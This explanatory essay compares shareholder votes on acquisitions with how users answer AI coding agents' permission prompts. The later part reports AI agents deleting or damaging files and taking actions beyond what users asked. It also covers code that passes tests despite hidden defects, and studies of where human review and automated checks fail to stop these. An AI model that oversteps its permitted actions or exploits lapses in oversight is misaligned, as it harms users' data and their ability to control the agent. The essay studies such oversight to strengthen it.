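The court's argument is strongest when shareholders know what went wrong and can refuse the deal without giving up a large gain. It is weaker when most of them haven't read the documents, or when many voters are arbitrageurs who need the deal to close. In those cases, a yes vote may remove a later check on the directors despite having done little to constrain them.

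Requiring a fully informed vote is supposed to protect shareholders from hidden misconduct, but they may need a lawsuit to uncover that misconduct. When the food company Del Monte agreed to sell itself to private equity firms, its proxy statement gave little sign of misconduct. Documents obtained in a shareholder lawsuit showed that the company's own banker, Barclays Capital, had secretly steered the sale so that it could also earn fees for financing the buyers. The case ended with an $89.4 million payment. Under *Corwin*, a court can dismiss a suit before shareholders get such documents, leaving them to rely on public information or sue separately to inspect the company's records.

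## Deals with and without a required vote

The best evidence that shareholder votes restrain managers comes from comparing acquisitions that need approval with similar ones that don't. If managers hold back because they fear losing a vote, the deals that need approval should be better, even if shareholders approve every deal they vote on. Similar deals are hard to find in the US because buyers can often choose whether to hold a vote, and those that expect opposition can avoid one. UK companies had much less choice until July 2024.

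### The UK's 25% rule

Under the former UK rule, a listed company needed its own shareholders' approval to buy a business that was large relative to itself. *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?* (Becht, Polo and Rossi, 2016) describes the four size tests used in the later years of the study. The company compared the target's gross assets, profits and gross capital (roughly, shares plus debt) with its own, and the price of the deal with the market value of its own shares.

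If any one of these ratios was above 25%, the deal was a "Class 1" transaction and needed a vote. A "Class 2" deal, with its highest ratio between 5% and 25%, needed only a public announcement. The 25% threshold dated from the 1970s, though the exact tests changed several times.

Suppose a buyer with a market value of £400 million and gross assets of £500 million agrees to pay £80 million for a company with gross assets of £140 million. The price is only 20% of the buyer's market value, but the target's assets are 28% of the buyer's, so the deal needs a vote. Paying in cash instead of shares, or slightly lowering the price, would not change that.

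Executives usually knew early that they would face a vote. The company's bankers calculated the ratios while the deal was still being negotiated, and the regulator received them with a draft of the shareholder circular, typically six to eight weeks before the announcement. The contract with the seller had to be conditional on shareholder approval.

### Better returns without a single defeat

Becht and colleagues took a random half of the acquisitions that companies on London's main market made between 1992 and 2010. They left out financial companies, very small deals and deals announced alongside other news. Of the remaining 1,264 announcements, 383 needed a shareholder vote. Companies completed 332 of these deals, all with shareholder approval.

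Apathy and deterrence could each produce that record. But if shareholders approve anything, deals that need a vote should be no better than deals that don't. The researchers judged each deal by the change in the buyer's share price, relative to the market, over the three days around the announcement:

| | Vote required | No vote required |
|---|---|---|
| All completed deals: average return | 2.5% | 0.8% |
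| All completed deals: average gain or loss | +$41.2 million | −$3.9 million |
| Deals near the threshold: average return | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Deals near the threshold: average gain or loss | +$33.5 million | −$9.7 million |

In total, the buyers' shareholders gained $13.6 billion from the deals that needed a vote and lost $3 billion on the others. The average return without a vote was slightly positive, so the dollar losses must have come mainly from the larger buyers. The paper also reports a gain of 8 cents per dollar for deals with a vote, presumably per dollar spent on acquisitions, which would explain why it is so much larger than the 2.5% rise in the share price.

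This comparison alone proves little, because the deals that needed a vote were bigger relative to the buyer, and bigger deals may differ in other ways. Adjusting for deal size, form of payment and other characteristics left a gap of about two percentage points. The adjustment can't account for unrecorded factors, such as the chief executive's skill.

### Deals just above and just below 25%

A deal priced at 26% of the buyer's market value is much like one at 24%, but only the larger one needed a vote. Measuring size by this ratio, Becht and colleagues therefore compared the smallest deals that needed a vote with the largest that didn't. The gap in returns grew slightly, to between 2.5 and 3.7 percentage points after adjustments.

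That comparison uses only one of the four tests. For a stricter comparison, the researchers used a regression discontinuity, the method others had used to measure the influence of ISS. They subtracted 25 points from each of a deal's four ratios and kept the largest result. In the example above, the price gives −5 and the assets give +3. If the other two ratios are lower than the asset ratio, the deal scores +3 and should need a vote.

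The score didn't perfectly predict whether a deal needed a vote, because the regulator could replace a test that gave an odd result and the researchers' data may have contained errors. Seventeen deals scored above zero but had no vote, and 12 scored below zero but had one. The researchers allowed for this by dividing the jump in returns at a score of zero by the jump in the probability of a vote.

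Returns jumped by a statistically significant amount at the threshold. They did not jump at false thresholds five points higher and five points lower, and companies and deals on either side of the real threshold were similar in size, debt, form of payment and other respects. This is good evidence that something about crossing the threshold caused the higher returns. But the data are fairly thin. Only 249 deals had figures for all four ratios, and 174 of those were within 25 points of the threshold.

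The method would fail if companies could choose which side of the 25% threshold their deals fell on. If executives trimmed deals to avoid a vote, an unusual number would fall just under 25%. Becht and colleagues found no such cluster. They also found no shortage of deals just above the threshold, as there would have been if executives had dropped deals on learning that they needed approval.

The researchers conclude that the vote didn't change which deals companies made, at least near the threshold. But a sample of this size could miss a modest shift, and the number of deals near 25% wouldn't show whether boards dropped plans for much larger ones, such as buying a company 60% as large as their own.

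### Lower prices and lost auctions

If the vote left the choice of targets unchanged, the most likely explanation for the better returns is that buyers paid less. Becht and colleagues could check this only for the small part of the sample where the target's shares were listed. Near the threshold, buyers that needed a vote paid an average premium of 33% over the target's share price the day before, compared with 53% for buyers that didn't, but the difference is only weakly significant. Across deals of all sizes, it shrinks to about three percentage points, and the median premium is higher for buyers that needed a vote.

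Deals with a vote had a larger advantage in bidding contests, where buyers are most likely to overpay. The advantage was almost six percentage points when there were several bidders and about two when there was one, but only 14 completed deals had several bidders.

The abandoned deals are more informative. Twenty buyers that needed a vote withdrew after announcing a deal, and 16 of them had lost to a rival after refusing to raise their offer. In 14 of those contests, the winner was not subject to the UK rule. Only two of the buyers that didn't need a vote lost a deal this way. The executives of buyers that needed a vote may have stopped bidding because they doubted shareholders would approve a higher price. The vote could also have helped them bargain, since they could tell the seller that shareholders would refuse to pay more.

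Investors with shares in both companies did little to weaken this restraint in the 22 deals for which the researchers had data. Where the buyer's shares fell, the investors who still gained overall held only about 2% of the buyer.

The UK insurer Prudential faced this pressure in 2010, when it agreed to buy the Asian life insurance business of the US insurer AIG. Prudential's shares fell by 22% relative to the market in two days. ISS and another proxy adviser, PIRC, recommended voting against the deal, and a hedge fund publicly objected. Prudential's chief executive asked for a lower price, AIG refused, and the deal collapsed before shareholders could vote. Prudential's share price then recovered almost all of its loss.

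This deal is not in the sample, which excludes financial companies. Such open conflict was rare. ISS evaluated more than 400 UK deals from 2002 to 2010 and opposed only two.

### What the UK study leaves open

Besides holding a vote, a company making a Class 1 deal had to send shareholders a detailed circular approved by the regulator, and a sponsor (a bank or other adviser) had to vouch for the company's compliance with the rules. Preparing the circular could lead the company to examine the target more thoroughly. All of these requirements began at 25%, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the vote from the effect of the paperwork. The lost auctions suggest that the vote mattered, because a circular alone wouldn't stop a buyer from raising its bid, but part of the benefit may have come from better preparation.

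The results also depend on the stock market's first reaction, which is a forecast of a deal's success and can be wrong. They apply most clearly to deals near 25% of the buyer's size.

A gain for the buyer's shareholders is not necessarily a gain for the economy. If a buyer pays £80 million instead of £90 million for the same company, its shareholders are £10 million better off and the sellers are £10 million worse off. Becht and colleagues accept that we can learn little from their results about the benefit to society as a whole. But a lower price is still relevant evidence of whether a vote restrains the managers who must win it. These votes pass the second part of the test for a rubber stamp, because the need for approval seems to have changed the proposals.

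### How US buyers avoid a vote

In the United States, a buyer can avoid a shareholder vote by paying partly in cash to stay below the stock exchanges' 20% threshold. Suppose a company with 100 million shares, each worth $50, agrees to pay $1.5 billion for another company. If it pays entirely in shares, it must issue 30 million of them and hold a vote. If it pays $550 million in cash and the rest with 19 million new shares, it needs no vote.

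The best-known example is Kraft's purchase of Cadbury in 2010. Warren Buffett, Kraft's largest shareholder with 9.4% of the stock, thought the price was too high and opposed the deal. But Kraft was incorporated in Virginia, where the law did not give the buyer's shareholders a vote. The stock exchange's rule did require one at first, and Kraft had already sent out the voting materials, but it then cut the stock portion of its offer and escaped the rule. Becht and colleagues note that Cadbury was large enough relative to Kraft that the UK rule would have required a vote if Kraft had been a UK company listed in London.

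This escape route makes simple comparisons of US deals hard to interpret. Burch and colleagues found that the market reacted well to deals with high support, but companies may hold votes mainly on deals they expect shareholders to like. *Vote Avoidance and Shareholder Voting in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Li, Liu and Wu, 2018) includes vote avoidance in its analysis of US deals from 1995 to 2015 in which the buyer paid at least partly in shares.

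Managers may have innocent reasons to avoid a vote. They may understand a complicated deal better than most shareholders do, and the target's value may change before a vote can be completed. If these were the usual reasons, deals that avoided a vote should have done at least as well as those that were put to one.

Li and colleagues studied deals paid for with a mix of cash and shares that would have required a vote if the buyer had paid only in shares. When the buyer used enough cash to avoid the vote, its return around the announcement was 3.0 percentage points lower than when a vote was still required. For the average buyer, worth $3.2 billion, the difference is about $96 million. Buyers that avoided a vote also made higher offers.

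Some of them seem to have prepared early. In the year before the announcement, they issued more shares, paid out less to shareholders and built up cash. Companies avoided a vote more often when the deal was risky and when there were signs that their managers might put their own interests first. The lower returns may therefore partly reflect worse managers, who would have made worse deals even with a vote.

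To deal with this problem, Li and colleagues compared deals paid for entirely in shares that fell just above the 20% line with those just below it. They argue that these buyers had no cash to adjust and couldn't control the exact percentage of new shares. Deals that needed a vote had returns 4.3 percentage points higher, worth more than $140 million to the average buyer. Their buyers also overpaid less, and the merged companies performed better afterwards.

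The argument has a gap because a buyer at 21% could have added a little cash to get below 20%, which would have removed its deal from the all-share group. The buyers that stayed just above 20% may have been the ones that didn't mind a shareholder vote. The UK result is therefore more convincing, but it helps that two different rules in two countries produced results in the same direction.

### Why the benefit depended on institutions

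The gain from a required vote in the all-share deals was concentrated among buyers with high institutional ownership. Managers were also less likely to avoid a vote at companies where institutions owned more of the stock.

Li and colleagues explain that few individual shareholders could analyze the mass of complicated information in a large merger, but institutions have the resources and incentive to do so.

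This fits the theory that deterrence works only if voters would really refuse. Requiring approval from people who won't examine the request may therefore only add delay. The contrast doesn't prove the theory, though, because companies with many institutional owners tend to differ from others in more ways than who votes.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that chief executives were more likely to leave after a merger if shareholder support had been weak or if they had avoided a vote. So shareholders or the board may still judge managers who avoid a vote.

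### Earlier and fuller disclosure

A required vote also changes what companies tell their shareholders. *Shareholder Voting and Disclosure in M&As* (Do, Garcia Osma and colleagues, 2023) studied US buyers from 1995 to 2019, about 40% of which needed shareholder approval under the 20% rule. Buyers that needed approval filed more reports with the SEC between announcing and closing the deal. They were also more likely to publish the merger agreement promptly, estimate the savings and extra revenue from combining the companies, and forecast the merged company's earnings.

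The pattern held in a comparison of all-share deals above and below the 20% line. It did not appear among the target companies in the same deals or in the buyers' earlier disclosures, so these buyers weren't simply more open in general.

More disclosure is useful only if it contains new information. Do and colleagues found that companies that published earnings forecasts later earned more, and that this link was stronger where shareholders had a vote. Extra reports from these buyers were also associated with a smaller gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell the shares. That gap usually narrows when traders worry less that others know more than they do.

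The disclosures also made the votes harder to interpret. After companies that needed approval disclosed more, short-term institutional investors sold more of their shares. Support was then higher, and the deals were more likely to close. If a company releases its news before the record date, investors who dislike the deal can sell and leave the vote to those who like it. Short-term investors also trade before a target's shareholders vote, but in that case they tend to buy.

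Even if support was higher partly because doubters had sold their shares, the company had to explain itself, which it might not have done without a vote.

### Why the UK abolished the vote

In May 2023, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed ending the shareholder vote on large acquisitions (*Primary Markets Effectiveness Review*, 2023). It was worried about London's stock market, where the number of listed companies had fallen by about 40% since 2008. The new rules (*PS24/6*, 2024) took effect on July 29, 2024. A company whose deal reaches the 25% threshold must now publish details of it but no longer needs shareholder approval (Cleary Gottlieb, *Publication of Final UK Listing Rules*).

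Shareholders still vote on whether a company should leave the stock market and on reverse takeovers, in which the target is at least as large as the buyer or the deal fundamentally changes the business.

The FCA argued mainly that the vote put UK companies at a disadvantage when they competed for acquisitions. Its second *Primary Markets Effectiveness Review* paper (December 2023) reports that sellers often left UK bidders off their shortlists because the bidders' shareholders might refuse the deal, or asked those bidders for a higher price or for a large fee if the deal fell through. Each shareholder circular cost the company £1 million to £2 million, and companies published about 15 a year for large transactions that didn't also need a prospectus.

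The FCA estimated that UK buyers might be paying up to 2% more because of the rules, or as much as £24.1 million per deal. Becht and colleagues, however, had found that buyers that needed a vote paid less. Both findings could be partly right, since a seller may demand more from a bidder whose shareholders might reject the deal, while the bidder's executives may refuse to go as high as their rivals. But the FCA's figure relies heavily on information from companies and their advisers, who had an interest in ending the rules.

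Becht and colleagues could also cite the lost auctions as evidence that UK bidders avoided overpaying, while the FCA could cite them as evidence that those bidders may have missed good deals. Deciding between these readings would require knowing how the deals turned out for the winners and how they would have turned out for the UK bidders.

The FCA also looked for signs of a wider "deals gap". In most years from 2012, acquisitions by UK-listed companies were smaller relative to the value of the stock market than those by US-listed companies. The gap was less evident between the UK and other countries, including Germany, where boards can generally make acquisitions without a vote. The number of listed companies fell in the UK, but the United States and the European Union also had large declines. The vote was therefore probably not the main cause of either the smaller acquisitions or the fall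 in listings, and the FCA listed many other reasons why companies choose one stock market over another.

### The regulator's concession about deterrence

The FCA also abolished most votes on related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and its directors or large shareholders. Previously, independent shareholders had to approve any that reached 5% of the company's size. The FCA found only 19 such votes between 2017 and 2022, excluding votes to ratify something the board had already done. It said these votes "usually result in approval".

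But the FCA conceded that the prospect of a vote might deter companies from considering some of these transactions, and said the value of this deterrent was hard to assess. It also accepted that boards might pursue riskier large acquisitions once shareholders could no longer block them. In its December paper, it acknowledged that some companies had dropped deals after hearing from shareholders.

The FCA's cost-benefit analysis nevertheless gave no figure for worse deals, saying that it wasn't practicable to predict how future transactions would turn out. It estimated that publishing fewer circulars for large transactions would save £15 million to £30 million in the first year. The UK study's results near the threshold imply a difference of about $43 million per deal for the buyer's shareholders, or roughly £27 million at 2011 exchange rates. If that estimate is roughly right, a couple of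 worse deals a year could cost those shareholders more than all the savings on circulars.

The FCA named the study by Becht and colleagues but set it aside as unreliable for predicting the effects of the change. It objected that such research compares companies in different countries, with different laws and investors, but this study compared UK deals with other UK deals under the same listing rules. The FCA also objected, with better reason, that a study of announced deals can't count the bids that UK companies never got the chance to make.

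### What investors said

Institutional investors overwhelmingly wanted to keep the vote. Of the 76 formal responses on large transactions, about 31 came from investors and their representatives, who strongly opposed removing it. Another 21, many from companies, law firms and market operators, supported removing it. Ten, mostly from accountants and sponsors, preferred to keep a vote for deals above a certain size.

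Brunel Pension Partnership, a pension investor, argued in its *Response to FCA on Listings* (2023) that removing prior approval would expose shareholders to losses in the short and medium term. The PLSA, a trade body for UK pension schemes, wrote in its response, *Consultation Paper CP23/31*, that reducing shareholders' influence was not the way to deliver growth. Other investors told the FCA that boards might commit companies to large deals against shareholders' wishes, and cited deals they thought had been abandoned partly because of the prospect of a vote.

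The FCA pointed out that these investors also put a great deal of money into foreign companies whose shareholders have no such vote. The investors offered no evidence that they would pay more for UK shares because of the vote. Some replied that the threat of lawsuits restrains US boards, whereas shareholders rarely sue in the UK. If so, abolishing the vote would leave UK shareholders with less protection than US shareholders have.

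The FCA pointed to the powers shareholders keep. Holders of 5% of a UK company's shares can call a general meeting, a majority can remove directors, and any shareholder can sell. But shareholders will often use these powers only after a deal is done, when the share price may already have fallen.

Large investors were less worried than small ones, because they expected boards to consult them privately before a major deal. Others disliked the prospect of private consultations, since the biggest shareholders would get information before everyone else. With a formal vote, all shareholders get the same documents and a say in proportion to their shares.

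### Deals since July 2024

The FCA had presented fuller disclosure as part of the replacement for the vote, but its final rules required less than it had proposed. The law firm Freshfields notes in *Reform of the UK listing regime rules finalised* that they dropped a proposed requirement for two years of financial information on the target.

The repeal creates a natural test of the earlier findings. If the vote alone caused the better returns, the jump at 25% should have disappeared in deals announced since July 2024. If disclosure mattered too, part of the jump should remain, because companies must still publish more about deals above that threshold.

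No study seems to have made this comparison yet, and there may be too few deals for a reliable one for some time. The strictest test by Becht and colleagues used 174 deals from a random half of the acquisitions over 19 years, which suggests about 18 usable deals a year in the whole market. The FCA plans a formal review of the new rules five years after they took effect, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *UK listing reforms radical reset to take effect on 29 July 2024* (2024). At the earlier rate, there would be only about 90 such deals by then.

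## How people answer AI agents' requests for approval

The makers of AI agents have records of how users answer requests for approval. They can also test people with fake requests, whereas researchers can't test shareholders with fake mergers. The most detailed public figures come from the AI company Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file.

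### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Refusals fell from 7% to 3%, but not necessarily because users became less careful. The agent may have made fewer bad requests, and the people who still saw prompts in August may differ from those who saw them in March.

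Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for individual commands. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users examine plans but often approve commands by reflex. It at least shows that users don't approve every request. Shareholders are similarly selective, approving nearly all of management's proposals but rejecting most of each other's.

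A user can reject a plan without finding anything wrong with it. Someone who asks for a new login page may read a sensible plan and realize they would rather keep the old page and fix one button. Rejecting the plan wastes almost no work, because the agent hasn't started building. Few people have similar preferences about whether the agent should list the files in a folder.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It sorted 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code by likely reason. In 32% of them, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users had changed their requirements in only 5%, but such changes may matter more for plans, which users see before they have committed to an approach.

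Users also often correct agents without being prompted. In the real coding sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) examined, users pushed back on the agent's work after roughly 46% of their instructions. They can judge that work by whether it does what they wanted, whereas with a permission prompt they have to judge a command before it has had any effect.

### Permission given in advance

The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see, and many users have reduced how many they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

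Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched off Claude Code's approval prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. These choices resemble a shareholder's standing instruction to vote with the board, since the user approves commands that the agent hasn't yet written.

Experienced users more often let Claude Code run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions do so in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

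That is plausible, but users who have turned off the prompts have more need to interrupt the agent, because no prompt stops it for them. They also have to notice the problem in time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents that operate a screen. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

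### Harm in real sessions

Some commands that users allow do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Some reports belong to both groups. Reports of damage leave out the harmful commands that users refused, so they can't show how often review works.

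Anthropic compared manual approval with its auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous. The company had an AI model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A grade of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

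These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automated ones. The percentages would then mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode. Users also choose their mode, perhaps based on how risky the work is. The gap held at every level of severity the company tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't resolve either problem.

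### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

The tester study in the same account avoids both problems. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

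Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. These figures imply the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
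| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column shows that these testers would have added little as a backup. They refused about 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the automated check. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat.

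This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, nearly all of which deserve a yes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both call it a core vulnerability of asking people to approve each action.

Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, though, because testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or they may not have understood the commands. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start.

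### The testers' stakes and the company's

The testers were working in a practice environment, not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A programmer who approves the deletion of a database at work may lose months of data and perhaps a job. Some testers may have recognized the command as dangerous and approved it anyway because nothing in the environment mattered. If so, the 13.6% underestimates what people catch at work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful and raised the figure.

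Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers, and told customers the change would let the agent work longer without interruption. It also chose the dangerous commands and designed the automated check. An outside vendor recorded the answers, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small biases to explain. But no independent group has repeated the study.

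A fair comparison also needs the share of safe commands refused, since a check that blocked everything would have a 100% catch rate. The August account doesn't give that share for the testers or the automated check in the study. In the March tests, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff.

In those tests, the automated check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. When it missed a case, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the check is "arguably a regression", and that it shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. The August study compares the check with testers' actual behavior, which is the right comparison for most users but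 not for the careful ones.

Real users approved 97% of prompts and refused 3%. If they refused dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6%, and refused nothing else, about 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous, which is hard to believe. Either real users are more careful than the testers, or most of their refusals were of harmless commands they didn't want. In the second case, the few refusals in the records are even weaker evidence about safety than they appear to be.

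### Problems that seldom appear

People often miss rare things they are looking for, even when searching is their only task. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, a rough imitation of baggage X-rays. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. After many pictures without a tool, they gave up each search sooner.

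Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a screening practice, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases as a separate set, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

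Some of these misses may be mistakes in responding rather than in seeing. When Fleck and Mitroff let people take back their last answer in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), most of the effect disappeared. People had been pressing "nothing there" out of habit and noticing the target a moment too late. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that in harder pictures, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Even errors that people notice quickly are a problem for permission prompts, because a command may finish running before the user can take back the approval.

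Serious mistakes by agents are probably rare too. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, and that figure includes ordinary actions like emailing a customer. But reading a command differs from searching a picture, because a person may look straight at the dangerous part and not understand it. The experiments make it likely that people catch a smaller share of dangerous commands when such commands are rare, but they don't show how much smaller.

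Skipping the check may even be reasonable for the user. The usual argument for rational apathy doesn't apply, because the user's answer, unlike a small shareholder's vote, decides the matter. But if one request in 1,000 would do harm and a proper check takes 30 seconds, finding a harmful one takes more than eight hours on average. That is worth doing to save a company's customer records but not a scratch file, and the user has to decide how closely to read a request before knowing which is at stake.

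### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have had a similar problem for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

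Many of those overrides were correct. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode about 53% of more than 157,000 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% of them appropriate. Like a pass rate, an override rate doesn't show how many decisions were right, so the researchers had to review individual cases to find that nearly half of the sampled overrides were questionable.

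People also paid less attention to each alert when they received more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the likelihood that the clinician accepted a reminder fell by about 30%. Clinicians were also less likely to accept reminders that were repeated for the same patient. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians paid less attention to a newly introduced alert over time, which suggests that the volume and repetition of alerts did more harm than long exposure.

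*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. In its model, each request uses some of the reviewer's attention, so past a certain point, sending more requests makes the results less safe. The paper contrasts a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred, which has more oversight but a worse outcome. The model doesn't involve human subjects, so where that point lies for real reviewers is unknown.

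The analogy with hospitals is limited because a doctor who ignores a drug alert is trusting a prescribing decision they have already made, while a person who approves an agent's command without checking it is trusting the agent.

### Trust in a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking the evidence oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using a simulated flight task. Students responded to events shown on accurate, clearly visible gauges, and some also had an automated aid that usually told them when an event occurred. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

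For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. Some treated passed tests as proof that a coding agent's code was correct.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people catch mistakes in an agent's code that tests miss. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but in the first round they fixed only 10 of 36 hidden defects (27.8%).

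Participants were usually confident in their solutions even when a hidden defect remained, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such tasks. The time they spent was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall success was about the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). If the difference is real, a single good result was enough to relax people again, and users of a good agent see far more than one good result in a row.

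### Careful people with careless habits

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to protect against reflexive approval. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet or outside services and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

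Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were hardly better, at 61%. They may see the code as their responsibility and the commands as a means of getting it. But a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure somebody, reported approving more without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

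This seems to conflict with what developers say about their own priorities. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that how closely people check an agent depends partly on the task's importance, the action's consequences, trust and time pressure. Both findings can be true if people check important work more closely than usual but still approve a great deal without reading it. Both surveys also rely on people's accounts of their own habits, which the confident participants who missed hidden defects give us reason to distrust. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

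Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve, without close review, several of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. This may be because they are more careful people, though general care in reviewing code made no clear difference.

### Reviewers who caught more

People do much better in studies where bad requests are common. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, August 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Across 409,000 decisions, about 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught roughly two-thirds of them. Although players knew the game was testing whether they could catch threats, 7% approved every command. Some of those who caught every threat did so partly by blocking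 nearly everything.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

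Approving an overreaching action was not always a mistake in this study. In the group that decided on each action individually, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was away. People seem to have considered what each action would do.

A second group in the study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the first group. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the first group. Fatigue does not easily explain the higher approval rate, because this group answered fewer prompts (about 11 instead of 18). Perhaps having set the rules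 made them feel protected. Yan also assigned some late recruits to this group without randomizing, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

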